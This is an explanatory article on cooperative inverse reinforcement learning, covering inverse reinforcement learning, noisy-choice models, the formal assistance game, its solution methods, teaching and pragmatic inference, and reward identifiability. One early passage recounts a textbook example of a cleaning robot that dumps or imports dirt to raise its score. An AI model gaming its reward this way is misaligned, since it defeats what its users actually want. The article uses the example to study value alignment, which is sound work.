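# Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and the communication of preferences to AI agents

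## Inferring what a person wants from what she does

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a person and an AI assistant who work towards the same goal, which only the person knows. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced it as a formal statement of the value alignment problem, which is how to get an autonomous system to act on the values of the people around it. Later work usually calls the model an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, a number that scores how well things go for the person, and the assistant has to infer from her behaviour what earns it. Anything she does in front of the assistant may therefore reveal something about her preferences, whether or not she means it to. The model takes most of its methods from an older field, inverse reinforcement learning, but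 differs from it in two ways.

### Why not simply state the objective

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and somebody has to write the rule that hands out the reward. This is easy for chess, where a win can earn 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, but housework has no such rule. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field and its counterpart in economics, Rawat and Rust repeat a remark by Christiano and colleagues that the theory gives no guidance on which reward would train a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg.

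A plausible guess can go badly wrong. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their standard AI textbook, Russell and Norvig (1995) imagine a machine that vacuums a floor and scores points for the amount of dirt it cleans up in a shift. A clever machine would bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. In the version that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues retell from a later edition, the robot repeatedly dumps the dirt it has collected and cleans it up again. Neither machine is faulty, since each does the best it can by its score. Russell and Norvig explain that a sensible designer might pick such a score because the weight of the dirt is easier to measure than the cleanliness of the floor, which is what the owner cares about.

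The owner's behaviour contains information that the score leaves out. She sweeps when the floor is dirty, and she never scatters dirt just to sweep it up. An assistant that could infer her objective from her behaviour would not need her to write it down correctly.

### A corridor as a decision process

A small example introduces the vocabulary needed to make that idea precise. A flat has a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. The kitchen, with a coffee machine, is at square 1, and the front door, with a parcel beside it, is at square 5. A woman stands on square 3 while a household robot watches her. She wants either the coffee or the parcel.

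A Markov decision process describes a situation like this with the following ingredients.

- The state s is everything about the situation that matters for what happens next. Here it is the square she stands on.
- The actions a are what she can do: step left or step right.
- The transition function T(s′|s,a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. In this corridor every step succeeds. If the corridor were cluttered, the function might give 0.8 to the next square and 0.2 to staying put.
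- The reward function R(s,a;θ) gives the immediate payoff. The reward parameter θ stands for her preferences, so here θ is either "coffee" or "parcel". She gets 10 for the step that brings her to the thing she wants, which ends the walk, and 0 for every other step.
- The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward loses a tenth of its value for each step of delay.

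"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how she got there. The modeller therefore has to include enough information in the state. If a neighbour sometimes takes the parcel in, for instance, the square alone is no longer enough. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the usefulness of the whole framework depends on what the modeller includes in the state.

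A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. An optimal policy collects the largest expected sum of discounted rewards. To compare single actions, one computes a Q-value, the total she can expect if she takes action a now and acts as well as possible afterwards:

Q(s,a;θ) = R(s,a;θ) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) max Q(s′,a′;θ),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over her next actions a′. Suppose she wants coffee. If she steps left from square 3, she reaches the kitchen on her second step, and the reward loses a tenth once: Q = 0.9 × 10 = 9. If she steps right, she has to come back and arrives on her fourth step, so Q = 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. The wrong direction costs her 1.71. If she wants the parcel, the same two numbers change places.

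She knows everything in this description. The robot sees the squares and the steps but not θ, so its problem can be modeled as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which part of the state is hidden from the decision-maker. In the standard form, as in *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning* (2025), the decision-maker receives an observation after each action, with a probability that depends on the hidden state. It keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over what it cannot see, and its policy maps beliefs to actions. Here the hidden part is what the person wants, whereas in robotics it is often something physical, such as the robot's exact position.

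### Inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for good behaviour. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, posed the reverse problem. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it as determining which reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of its environment.

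Inferring what a person wants is more useful to a robot than copying what she does, because a copied habit is tied to its surroundings. If the coffee machine moves to the other end of the corridor, a robot that has learned "from square 3, go left" can't use that rule to reach it, but one that has learned "she wants coffee" can compute a new route. For this reason, Ramachandran and Amir call the reward function the most succinct, robust and transferable description of a task.

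Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the first methods for inferring a reward function from behaviour. Two of their three algorithms need the agent's complete policy, while the third needs only a finite set of observed paths. Since many reward functions fit the same behaviour, they added a rule of thumb for choosing the one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule makes the search a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

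All this assumes that the person acts optimally for her own reward, in isolation, as if no robot existed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this assumption demonstration by expert. Taken literally, it makes inference in the corridor trivial, because only someone who wants coffee steps left from square 3, so a single step reveals her goal. It also makes inference brittle, since one absent-minded step leads the robot to the wrong goal and a step back the other way contradicts every hypothesis it has. According to Rawat and Rust, Ziebart and colleagues raised the same complaint about the margin methods in 2010, arguing that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, and that the modeller's list of relevant features always misses something the expert cared about.

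### Noisy choice and Bayes' rule

The usual remedy is to assume that she tends towards better actions without always taking the best one. The Boltzmann model, named after the physicist whose formula it borrows, makes this exact:

P(a|s,θ) = exp(βQ(s,a;θ)) / Σ exp(βQ(s,a′;θ)),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ open to her. More briefly, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ). Costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. The number β, often called the rationality parameter, sets how much rarer. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows without limit she always takes the best action, which brings back the perfect expert. β has no meaning apart from the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the predictions as they were.

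This formula is a behavioural model: it runs from preferences to behaviour. Bayes' rule turns it round.

P(θ|s,a) = P(a|s,θ) P(θ) / Σ P(a|s,θ′) P(θ′)

P(θ) is the robot's belief before it sees the action, P(θ|s,a) its belief afterwards, and the sum runs over every candidate θ′. Say the robot starts at one half for each goal and assumes β = 1. She steps left. Someone who wants coffee does that with probability e⁹/(e⁹ + e^7.29), about 0.85, and someone who wants the parcel with probability 0.15. The robot's belief in coffee becomes

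0.85 × 0.5 / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85.

She steps left again, from square 2 into the kitchen. The two probabilities are now 0.87 and 0.18, and the belief rises to 0.96. How fast it rises depends heavily on β:

| Assumed β | Belief in "coffee" after one step left | After two steps left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 84% |
| 1 | 85% | 96% |
| 3 | 99.4% | 99.99% |

Multiplying the evidence from separate steps in this way also assumes, as Ramachandran and Amir state, that her policy stays fixed. This means she does not change her behaviour in response to what has happened so far. The assumption fails if she notices that the robot has misunderstood her and acts differently as a result.

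Their own test compared this Bayesian method with Ng and Russell's on randomly generated decision processes of 10 to 1,000 states. The experts were two simulated agents, one that had stopped learning a little short of the optimum and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method recovered rewards closer to the true ones, and policies that lost less reward. These agents were only mildly imperfect, so the result is better evidence that the method tolerates small errors than that it works on people. Ziebart and colleagues tested a close relative of the Boltzmann model on real people and correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers in data they had held back. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where Barnes and colleagues fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips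 and improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%. Route choice is an easy case, though, because most drivers want to reach their destination and know the roads.

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) derive the Boltzmann formula from a model of a person who settles for good enough. They fix how far her choices fall short of the best on average and assume nothing else about her, which technically means taking the distribution with the highest entropy. A larger shortfall gives a lower β. They also show that the formula applies to many kinds of behaviour, including a choice between two options on a screen, a push on a robot's arm and a spoken instruction, provided one can say which alternatives the person had and what each would have meant for the robot's behaviour.

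Economists arrived at almost the same formula by assuming that she always chooses optimally but acts on passing influences that the observer cannot see. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that this explanation and one in which she likes to vary her actions yield identical choice probabilities, so no record of states and actions can distinguish them. Ramachandran and Amir's version computes Q slightly differently and, on Rawat and Rust's reading, treats her departures from the optimum as errors. The choice of explanation hardly matters for predicting her next step. It matters more for an assistant, which should correct her errors but not interfere when she has a good reason that it cannot see.

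β itself is a guess, and the two ways of getting it wrong are not equally bad. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports, from theory and experiments, that overestimating β does particular harm to the inferred reward. The table shows how this can happen. If the woman wanted the parcel and took her first step left without thinking, a robot that assumes β = 1 is 85% sure of the wrong goal, which leaves room for doubt. A robot that assumes β = 3 is 99.4% sure. The same study found that a noisy model with a β learned from data can approximate many known systematic biases well enough to improve inference.

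That last finding is limited because the formula makes the better action more probable for any positive β. A woman who firmly believes that the coffee machine is by the front door will walk the wrong way every time, and no positive β predicts that. A low β only keeps the robot from drawing strong conclusions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues on broader grounds that accurate inference needs richer models of how people reason. The simple model is still the default, including in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots on people's choices between pairs of answers. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) keeps the formula but varies β between judgements, lowering it where a bias probably distorted the choice.

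### Two flaws in the simple plan

Together, these ideas suggest that a robot could help a person by watching her, inferring her reward function, and then acting on it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two flaws in this simple plan.

A robot that watches someone in the morning will soon infer that she puts a high value on coffee. If it then adopts her reward function as its own, it will try to get coffee for itself, which helps no one. This is easy to fix by making the robot's objective, from the start, to get the person what she wants. It then uses what it learns about θ to work out how to do that, so her taste for coffee gives it a reason to bring her a cup.

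The other flaw is harder to repair, because it lies in the expert assumption itself. Making coffee efficiently is an inefficient way to teach a watching robot what one wants. Suppose the two candidates had been coffee and tea, both kept in the kitchen. Each step toward the kitchen would have been equally likely under either, so the robot's belief would have stayed at one half all the way down the corridor. She could have shown the robot which she wanted by stopping to point at the coffee tin. But pointing brings her no closer to a cup, so a person who acts as if she were alone never does it. If she does it anyway, a robot that relies on the Boltzmann model learns nothing, because pointing is equally useless for getting coffee or tea.

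Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe how a sensible person would instead teach a robot to make coffee. She would explain the steps, show the robot where the spare coffee is, and warn it about leaving a pot on the heating plate. The robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or try making a cup under her guidance, even if its first attempts were bad. Standard inverse reinforcement learning allows none of this, because it assumes that the expert acts as if she were alone and that the robot learns only by observing her.

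## The cooperative game and its solution

Pointing at the coffee tin makes sense only if someone is watching and will act on it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore put both parties into a single game, in which the person can consider what the assistant will learn from her actions when she chooses them. In an earlier model, published by Fern and colleagues in 2014, a machine also helps a person towards a goal it cannot see. But that model treats the person as part of the environment, so it cannot represent her reasons for teaching.

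### The rules of the game

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) includes an experiment that illustrates the definition. A woman and a robot assistant cook together. She wants either a sandwich, which takes two units of bread and one of meat, or tomato soup, which takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. At each step, each of them prepares one unit of an ingredient or does nothing. She cannot tell the robot which dish she wants, a restriction meant to imitate people's difficulty in specifying what they want.

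Formally, a CIRL game is a tuple ⟨S, {A_H, A_R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩, where the subscripts stand for "human" and "robot".

- S is the set of world states. Here a state records how much bread, meat and tomato is ready.
- A_H and A_R are the actions open to the person and to the assistant. In the kitchen each has four.
- T(s′|s,a_H,a_R) is the probability of the next state, given the present one and both actions.
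- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters, here "sandwich" and "soup".
- R(s,a_H,a_R;θ) is the reward, which both players receive. It is 1 for the right dish and 0 otherwise.
- P₀(s₀,θ) is the prior, a probability distribution over the first state and θ.
- γ is the discount factor.

A draw from P₀ fixes the first state and θ. Only the person sees θ. At every step, both the person and the assistant see the current state, each chooses an action, and they then see each other's actions. Both policies can use the whole history of states and actions, but only the person's can also use θ.

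The rewards are not part of that history. The assistant "receives" rewards in the sense that they measure how well it has done, but it cannot observe them during the game. If it could, it might learn what she wants by trial and error and would have less need to watch her.

Later versions change the order of moves. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) lets the person see the assistant's action before she chooses her own, because people can usually tell from the start of a robot's movement where it is going. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026), she moves first and the assistant replies within the same step. This matters in short games because an assistant that replies can learn from her first action before it acts, whereas one that moves at the same time has to act once before it has learned anything.

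### What the definition takes for granted

The definition assumes that the two players share one reward, the person knows θ, θ never changes, both players know the prior, and both see the whole state.

CIRL differs from the principal–agent problem in economics, where an employer designs incentives for an employee with his own goals, because the assistant has no goals apart from the reward it shares with the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute the whole difficulty to the assistant not knowing what that reward is, since a designer who could write down the right reward function could program it in. The shared reward also gives the person a reason to teach and the assistant a reason to learn, without a separate bonus for either.

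It is hard to find an interpretation of θ under which it is both fixed and known to the person. Hadfield-Menell discussed two interpretations in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. If θ stands for something like a person's overall welfare, it may well stay constant, but it is doubtful that she knows it. If it stands for how she feels from day to day, the usual assumptions about her behaviour are more reasonable, but it plainly changes. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that θ is fixed. The players repeat a game of one exchange many times, and θ may differ from round to round as long as the sequence of values does not depend on the players' actions.

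The person needs the common prior to work out what the assistant currently believes. The prior must also give her true θ a nonzero probability, because Bayes' rule can raise a probability that is too low but not one that is zero. Both players can see the state, so θ is the only hidden information in the game, and the standard solution method depends on this.

### One planner instead of two

In the simplest sense, solving the game means finding the pair of policies with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. This seems intractable, because the assistant has a belief about θ, the person needs a belief about that belief, the assistant then needs a belief about hers, and so on without end. For cooperative games in general, in which each player may see different things, the running time of the standard algorithms grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem.

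Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid the regress with a construction by Nayyar and colleagues. It adds an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players see, and so does not know θ. Before each step, the coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives the person a decision rule, which lists an action for every possible θ. In the kitchen, the rule might be "tomatoes if you want soup, bread if you want a sandwich". She takes the action listed for the dish she wants. The coordinator sees what she prepared and updates its belief about the dish.

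The coordinator is a single decision-maker that cannot observe the full state, so its problem is an ordinary POMDP. Each hidden state combines a world state with a value of θ, so there are |S|·|Θ| hidden states. In the kitchen example, with 0, 1 or 2 units of each ingredient, there are 27 world states and two dishes, which gives 54 hidden states. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that the coordinator's problem is equivalent to the original game. The coordinator can reproduce any pair of policies, and the two players can carry out any coordinator plan if each runs the coordinator's calculation.

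In a POMDP, the best action depends on the past only through the belief, so some optimal pair of policies uses only the current state and the assistant's belief, plus θ in the person's case. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic because the details it leaves out don't affect the decision. If two evenings have gone differently but have left the same food on the counter and the assistant with the same belief, the same next step is best on both. The regress also stops here, because the person has seen the same history and knows the prior and both policies, so she can calculate the assistant's belief.

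The drawback is that the coordinator has a very large number of choices. With four actions and two dishes, there are 4² = 16 decision rules for the person. The coordinator can pair each rule with any of the assistant's four actions, which gives 64 possibilities at every step. In general, the number is |A_H|^|Θ|·|A_R|, so with ten dishes it would exceed four million.

Malik and colleagues found a way to avoid nearly all of this. Planning for a POMDP works backwards from the last step. When the planner considers a plan σ for the assistant, it has already fixed the assistant's action a_R and the follow-up plan σ(a_H) for each thing the person might do. She knows both the state and θ, so the value of each of her actions under that plan follows directly:

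Q(s,a_H;θ) = Σ T(s′|s,a_H,a_R) V(s′;θ),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and V is the value of the follow-up plan σ(a_H), which the planner computed one step earlier. There is no need to search through decision rules for her, because the planner can fill in what she would choose. The value of the whole plan is then

V(s;θ) = R(s;θ) + γ Σ π(a_H|Q) Q(s,a_H;θ),

where the sum runs over her actions and π(a_H|Q) is the probability that she picks a_H when her options have these values. For a perfectly rational person, all the probability falls on the best action. The planner now has to compare only the assistant's own actions, four instead of 64, and Malik and colleagues prove that the result is still optimal.

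In a kitchen with two ingredients and three recipes, the old method took 394.5 seconds and the new one took 0.11. With four recipes, the old method ran out of memory on a computer with 16 gigabytes, while the new one handled six recipes in about 0.3 seconds. The same idea, combined with approximate planners, worked on a kitchen with about 10¹⁰ states.

The second formula also relaxes the assumption that the person never makes a mistake, which the original reduction needs in order to give the right policy for the assistant. Here π can be any rule that turns the values of her options (her Q-values) into probabilities, including the Boltzmann model. Her choices can therefore be noisy, but her Q-values now take account of how the assistant will respond. The formula does not cover someone whose choices depend on anything other than these values.

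Even so, the game remains hard to solve in general. Fisac and colleagues point out that POMDPs are PSPACE-complete, which means roughly that nobody knows a method that solves all of them in reasonable time. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that even in their repeated game of single exchanges, no efficient algorithm can guarantee, over the long run, more than a fraction 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which complexity theorists consider very unlikely. Their algorithms reach that fraction. The limit applies to the worst case, and some games are easy. Lazarski and Fisac describe a class of games where the person can signal every goal without doing the task any less well, and there finding the optimal pair of policies takes little more computation than planning for a known goal.

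### An assistant left on its own

The game is simpler when the person first shows the assistant something and then leaves it to work alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an apprenticeship game, with a learning phase and a deployment phase.

In the deployment phase the assistant gets no further evidence, so its belief b doesn't change. A policy's expected reward is the average of its expected total rewards under each θ, weighted by b(θ). Summing over time and averaging over θ can be done in either order, so this equals the policy's expected total reward under the mean reward function Σ b(θ)R(s,a;θ). The assistant therefore does best by planning as though this mean reward were the true one. This theorem extends a result of Ramachandran and Amir.

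In the accompanying example, a person wants paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1, and the assistant starts with a uniform prior over θ. She goes first and can make two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The assistant then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips.

Since the reward is linear in θ, the assistant needs only the mean of its belief about θ, m. It compares the expected rewards, which are 90(1 − m) for the staples, 50 for the mixture and 90m for the paperclips. The mixture is best only if m lies between 4/9 and 5/9. If the assistant has learned that θ is between 0 and 1/3, with every value equally likely, then m = 1/6. The expected rewards are then 75, 50 and 15, so it makes 90 staples.

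The mean of θ does not show how uncertain the assistant is. An assistant that is sure θ = 0.5 will make 50 of each, and so will one that thinks θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Learning the true value would raise the second assistant's expected reward from 50 to 90. It cannot learn the value once the person has gone, so its uncertainty no longer affects what it does. While she is still there, the uncertainty gives it a strong reason to watch her or ask.

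### Why an expert demonstration is not the best one

In her turn, an expert in the sense of standard inverse reinforcement learning considers only the two items she makes herself. She makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. She makes one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5, where all her options are worth the same.

An assistant that expects this behaviour can infer θ from what the expert makes. If she makes two staples, θ is below 0.5, with a mean of 0.25, so the assistant makes 90 staples. If she makes two paperclips, it makes 90 paperclips by the same reasoning. If she makes one of each, θ is exactly 0.5, and it makes 50 of each. This policy is the assistant's best response to the expert, meaning that it earns the most against her fixed policy.

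The person, however, can foresee all this. Her choice is really between 92 staples, 51 of each item, and 92 paperclips. These are worth 92(1 − θ), 51 and 92θ. She is indifferent between the first two when 92(1 − θ) = 51, that is, at θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry the other threshold is 51/92, about 0.554. Anywhere between them she should make one of each. At θ = 0.49, her options look like this:

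| She makes | Worth of her items | The assistant then makes | Worth of its items | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| 2 paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.10 | 45.08 |

The expert picks the first row. By giving up 0.02 on her own items, she could have raised the total from 46.92 to 51.

This proves that expert demonstration is, in general, not a best response to an assistant that expects it. In symbols, if π_E is the expert's policy and br(π) is the best response to π, then br(br(π_E)) ≠ π_E. If an assistant is designed to assume expert behaviour, its user has a reason to behave differently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to violate the assumption.

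The new pair of policies is stable. If the assistant knows that she makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, its mean belief after seeing her do so is still 0.5, and it still makes 50 of each. Over the whole uniform prior, the expected total rises only from 69 to about 69.27, because most values of θ lie outside that interval. Even if she could tell the assistant θ outright, the expected total would be only about 69.28. The example shows that teaching can increase the total, but gives little indication of how large the increase can be.

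### A simulated test

To estimate the size of the effect, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran an experiment in 2016 with simulated people on a grid. The reward of each square was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, each centred on a known spot. The weights made up θ, and they drew 500 random sets of them. In the first half of each run, the simulated person steered a robot while the robot's program observed. In the second half, the robot started from a random square and acted alone, using the reward function it had inferred. It inferred this function with the method that Ziebart and colleagues had used for the taxi drivers.

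The simulated person followed one of two policies. The expert simply collected as much reward as she could. The teacher chose the path τ that maximised

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

Here φ(τ) is the amount of each feature along the path, and φ_θ is the amount the robot would expect, on average, from someone with her preferences. The first term is the reward collected along the path. The second penalises paths that would mislead the robot about her preferences, and η sets the weight of this penalty. This rule approximates the best response, which would have taken far too long to compute.

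In the illustrated example, the expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned where the maximum was and little else. The teacher visited both areas of high reward. The measure of success was regret, the reward lost by acting on the inferred preferences instead of the true ones. Hadfield-Menell reports that teaching cut average regret from 11.3 to 0.2 with 3 features and from 16.1 to 4.3 with 10. With 10 features, the inferred rewards were still far from the true ones, and the distance between them fell only from 15.3 to 13.3. The robot therefore acted much better even though its estimate was not much more accurate overall.

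A follow-up varied β, the parameter in the Boltzmann model that sets how close to optimal the robot expects the person to be. Regret was lowest at an intermediate value. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from what it sees. Many reward functions share the same best path, so a teacher cannot show a robot that expects perfection which one is hers. If the robot allows for some noise, it can learn from small differences between paths.

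These teachers knew exactly how the robot would interpret them, so the experiment measures what a well-informed teacher could gain. It does not show whether real people teach this way. Malik and colleagues found some signs that they do in a small pilot study, which they describe as very preliminary.

### Levels of reasoning

The office example involved three steps of reasoning: the expert's choice, the assistant's interpretation of it, and the person's response to that interpretation. Lazarski and Fisac number such steps from 0 to 3. In the kitchen example, the steps are as follows.

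- The literal person (level 0) cooks as if she were alone. If she wants soup, all three ingredients are useful, and she starts with any of them with probability 1/3. If she wants a sandwich, she starts with bread or meat, with probability 1/2 each.
- The literal assistant (level 1) assumes that she is literal. Suppose it starts at even odds and sees her prepare bread. Its belief in the sandwich becomes (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6. Tomatoes would have settled the matter in favour of soup.
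- The teaching person (level 2) anticipates the literal assistant. If she wants soup she starts with tomatoes, because no other ingredient gives it away. If she wants a sandwich, she starts with bread.
- The pragmatic assistant (level 3) assumes that she is teaching. When it sees bread, it reasons that someone who wanted soup would have started with tomatoes, and its belief in the sandwich goes to 1.

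One assistant treats the slice of bread as weak evidence, while the other treats the same slice as conclusive. The word "pragmatic" comes from linguistics, where it describes a listener who considers why a speaker chose certain words over others.

The teaching person's goal differs between papers. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019), she chooses her actions purely to teach a literal assistant the objective. In CIRL, she wants the objective achieved and teaches only as far as that helps. In the office example, a person with θ = 0.3 therefore makes two staples, just as an expert would, because the assistant will do the right thing without a more exact message.

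There is no obvious level at which to stop, since a still cleverer person could anticipate the pragmatic assistant. Fisac and colleagues, who introduced the pairing of teaching person and pragmatic assistant into CIRL, look for a point at which further rounds change nothing. Their person follows a Boltzmann model with one addition:

P(a_H|s,b,a_R,θ) ∝ exp(βQ(s,b,a_H,a_R;θ)).

The value Q now depends on the assistant's belief b and on how the person's action will change it. The assistant uses this same formula in Bayes' rule to interpret her action. Because her choice rule and the assistant's interpretation depend on each other, the planner has to find a consistent pair at every step. The model's assumptions are that the person can estimate the assistant's belief from its behaviour and that her errors are noise.

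One example shows how much can depend on the assistant's interpretation alone. The person wants soup, but the assistant believes she wants salad. On her second turn, she does nothing. A person who wanted salad and was teaching the assistant would have added spinach, so the pragmatic assistant concludes that she wants soup, and they finish making it. The literal assistant sees the same actions but never works out that she wants soup.

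Fisac and colleagues also simulated a kitchen with four recipes, and counted how often each pair cooked the right one:

| The person's β | Literal person, literal assistant | Teaching person, pragmatic assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

At β = 1 her actions are so erratic that neither pair does well. Teaching helps most when she is fairly reliable but not perfect. Malik and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own four-recipe kitchen experiment, which also varied what the assistant assumed about her. When she taught, the pair got the dish right more than 90% of the time, even if she was noisy. When she did not teach, the success rate was about 70% if she was rational and about 40% if she was noisy. An assistant that misjudges her level can also misread her. Fisac and colleagues' figures don't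 include that risk, because each assistant was paired with the kind of person it expected.

### Agreement in advance

Teaching with bread is one good plan for the sandwich, and Malik and colleagues computed a solution that uses another. In the first round, the assistant prepares meat and a person who wants a sandwich does nothing. She can skip a turn because the two players have four turns between them over two rounds, and a sandwich needs only three, while soup needs all four. In the second round, both prepare bread, and the sandwich is ready as soon as it would have been under the other plan. But if she waits while the assistant is following the plan in which bread means sandwich and tomatoes mean soup, the assistant has no way to interpret her waiting.

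Two players who each adapt to the other may also fail to find a good plan. Hadfield-Menell proves that a pair of policies can be best responses to each other and still be worse than the best pair. In his example, a person demonstrates a task in a place where she cannot show whether she likes or dislikes lava, though the answer will matter later. Several routes are equally good, and she picks one at random. The assistant correctly infers nothing from her choice, as she expects, so neither can gain by changing policy alone. They would do better if they had agreed that one route means "I like lava" and another means "I don't". The opposite code would work equally well, but if they used different codes, the assistant would do the reverse of what she wants.

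Ananthakrishnan and colleagues treat this coordination problem separately from the problem of computation, using a repeated game in which the two players learn to work together. The person changes her policy rarely so that the assistant, which in this version sees the reward after each round, has time to catch up. The players' total shortfall from the 63% benchmark grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds. If they have agreed beforehand on a code in which she can announce a new policy, it grows only as the square root of T. Ignoring constants, the shortfall after 10,000 rounds would be 1,000 without the code and 100 with it.

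The original paper describes an optimal pair of policies as the best that the two could do if they coordinated perfectly before the person learned θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it clearly infeasible to program both parties in this way, since one of them is human, but they suggest that the solutions might help to train people as teachers. On the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell said that equilibria in these games should be thought about carefully. He saw their main value in showing the limits of communication, because if the optimal pair leaves part of the person's objective unknown to the assistant, no amount of skill on either side will communicate it in that setting.

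## What behaviour leaves undetermined about preferences

Some facts about a person's preferences never affect what she does, so an assistant could watch her for ever without learning them. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would single out its value, and only partially identifiable if a set of candidates would always remain. The size of that set depends on what the assistant already knows. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) describe exactly which reward functions remain when the assistant has the right behavioural model. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that if the assistant must also infer the behavioural model, her behaviour puts almost no limit on what she might want.

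### Two changes to the reward that leave behaviour alone

A woman can walk from home to her office either directly or through a café. Arriving at the office is worth 10 to her and the coffee is worth 3. With a discount factor of 0.9, the direct route is worth 10 and the route through the café is worth 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12.

Now suppose the reward for entering the café is 90 higher and the reward for leaving it is 100 lower. The route through the café is worth 93 + 0.9 × (−90), which is still 12. The two changes cancel because the loss of 100 comes one step after the gain, so it counts as 90 at the moment of entering. Under the original rewards she mildly likes coffee, while under the new ones she is overjoyed to enter the café and miserable to leave it, but observing her route cannot show which rewards she has.

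Ng and colleagues described this kind of change in 1999 under the name potential shaping. Two reward functions differ by potential shaping if

R₂(s,a,s′) = R₁(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ, the potential, can be any function that assigns a number to each state. In the example, Φ is 100 at the café and 0 elsewhere. The reward here may depend on the next state s′ as well as on the state and the action. Potential shaping lowers the value of everything she could do in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the differences between her options stay as they were. Adding a constant to every reward is a special case.

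The other change needs an action with an uncertain outcome. Suppose the woman can also take a bus, which is on time with probability 0.8. If an on-time bus is worth 10 to her and a late one 0, taking the bus is worth 8 on average. It is also worth 8 if an on-time bus is worth 5 and a late one 20, although someone with those preferences hopes the bus will be late. Skalse and Abate call this S′-redistribution, because it moves reward between the possible next states without changing any action's expected reward. It can also give any value to an outcome that never happens, so someone who watches her only on dry pavements learns nothing about how much she would mind slipping on ice.

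### What noisy and perfect choices reveal

If she follows the Boltzmann model with a β that the assistant knows, her complete policy determines her reward function up to these two changes. Skalse and Abate prove the same for a closely related model, in which a person maximises her reward plus a bonus for varying her actions.

The logarithm of the ratio between two choice probabilities shows why so much remains open:

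ln(P(a|s,θ) / P(a′|s,θ)) = β(Q(s,a;θ) − Q(s,a′;θ)).

In the corridor example, where β was 1, this formula recovers the 1.71 lost by a step in the wrong direction. But it gives only the differences in value between actions in the same state, not how good it is to be in that state. In a problem with five states and two actions, her policy consists of five free numbers, one probability for each state, while a reward for every state and action consists of ten, so the policy cannot determine the reward.

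The ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same as when the assistant observed the human. Potential shaping and redistribution never change which of two policies earns more in that environment, so every remaining candidate reward ranks all policies correctly, and the assistant can plan with any of them. If the assistant does not know β, it also cannot determine the scale of the rewards, but the scale does not affect the ranking.

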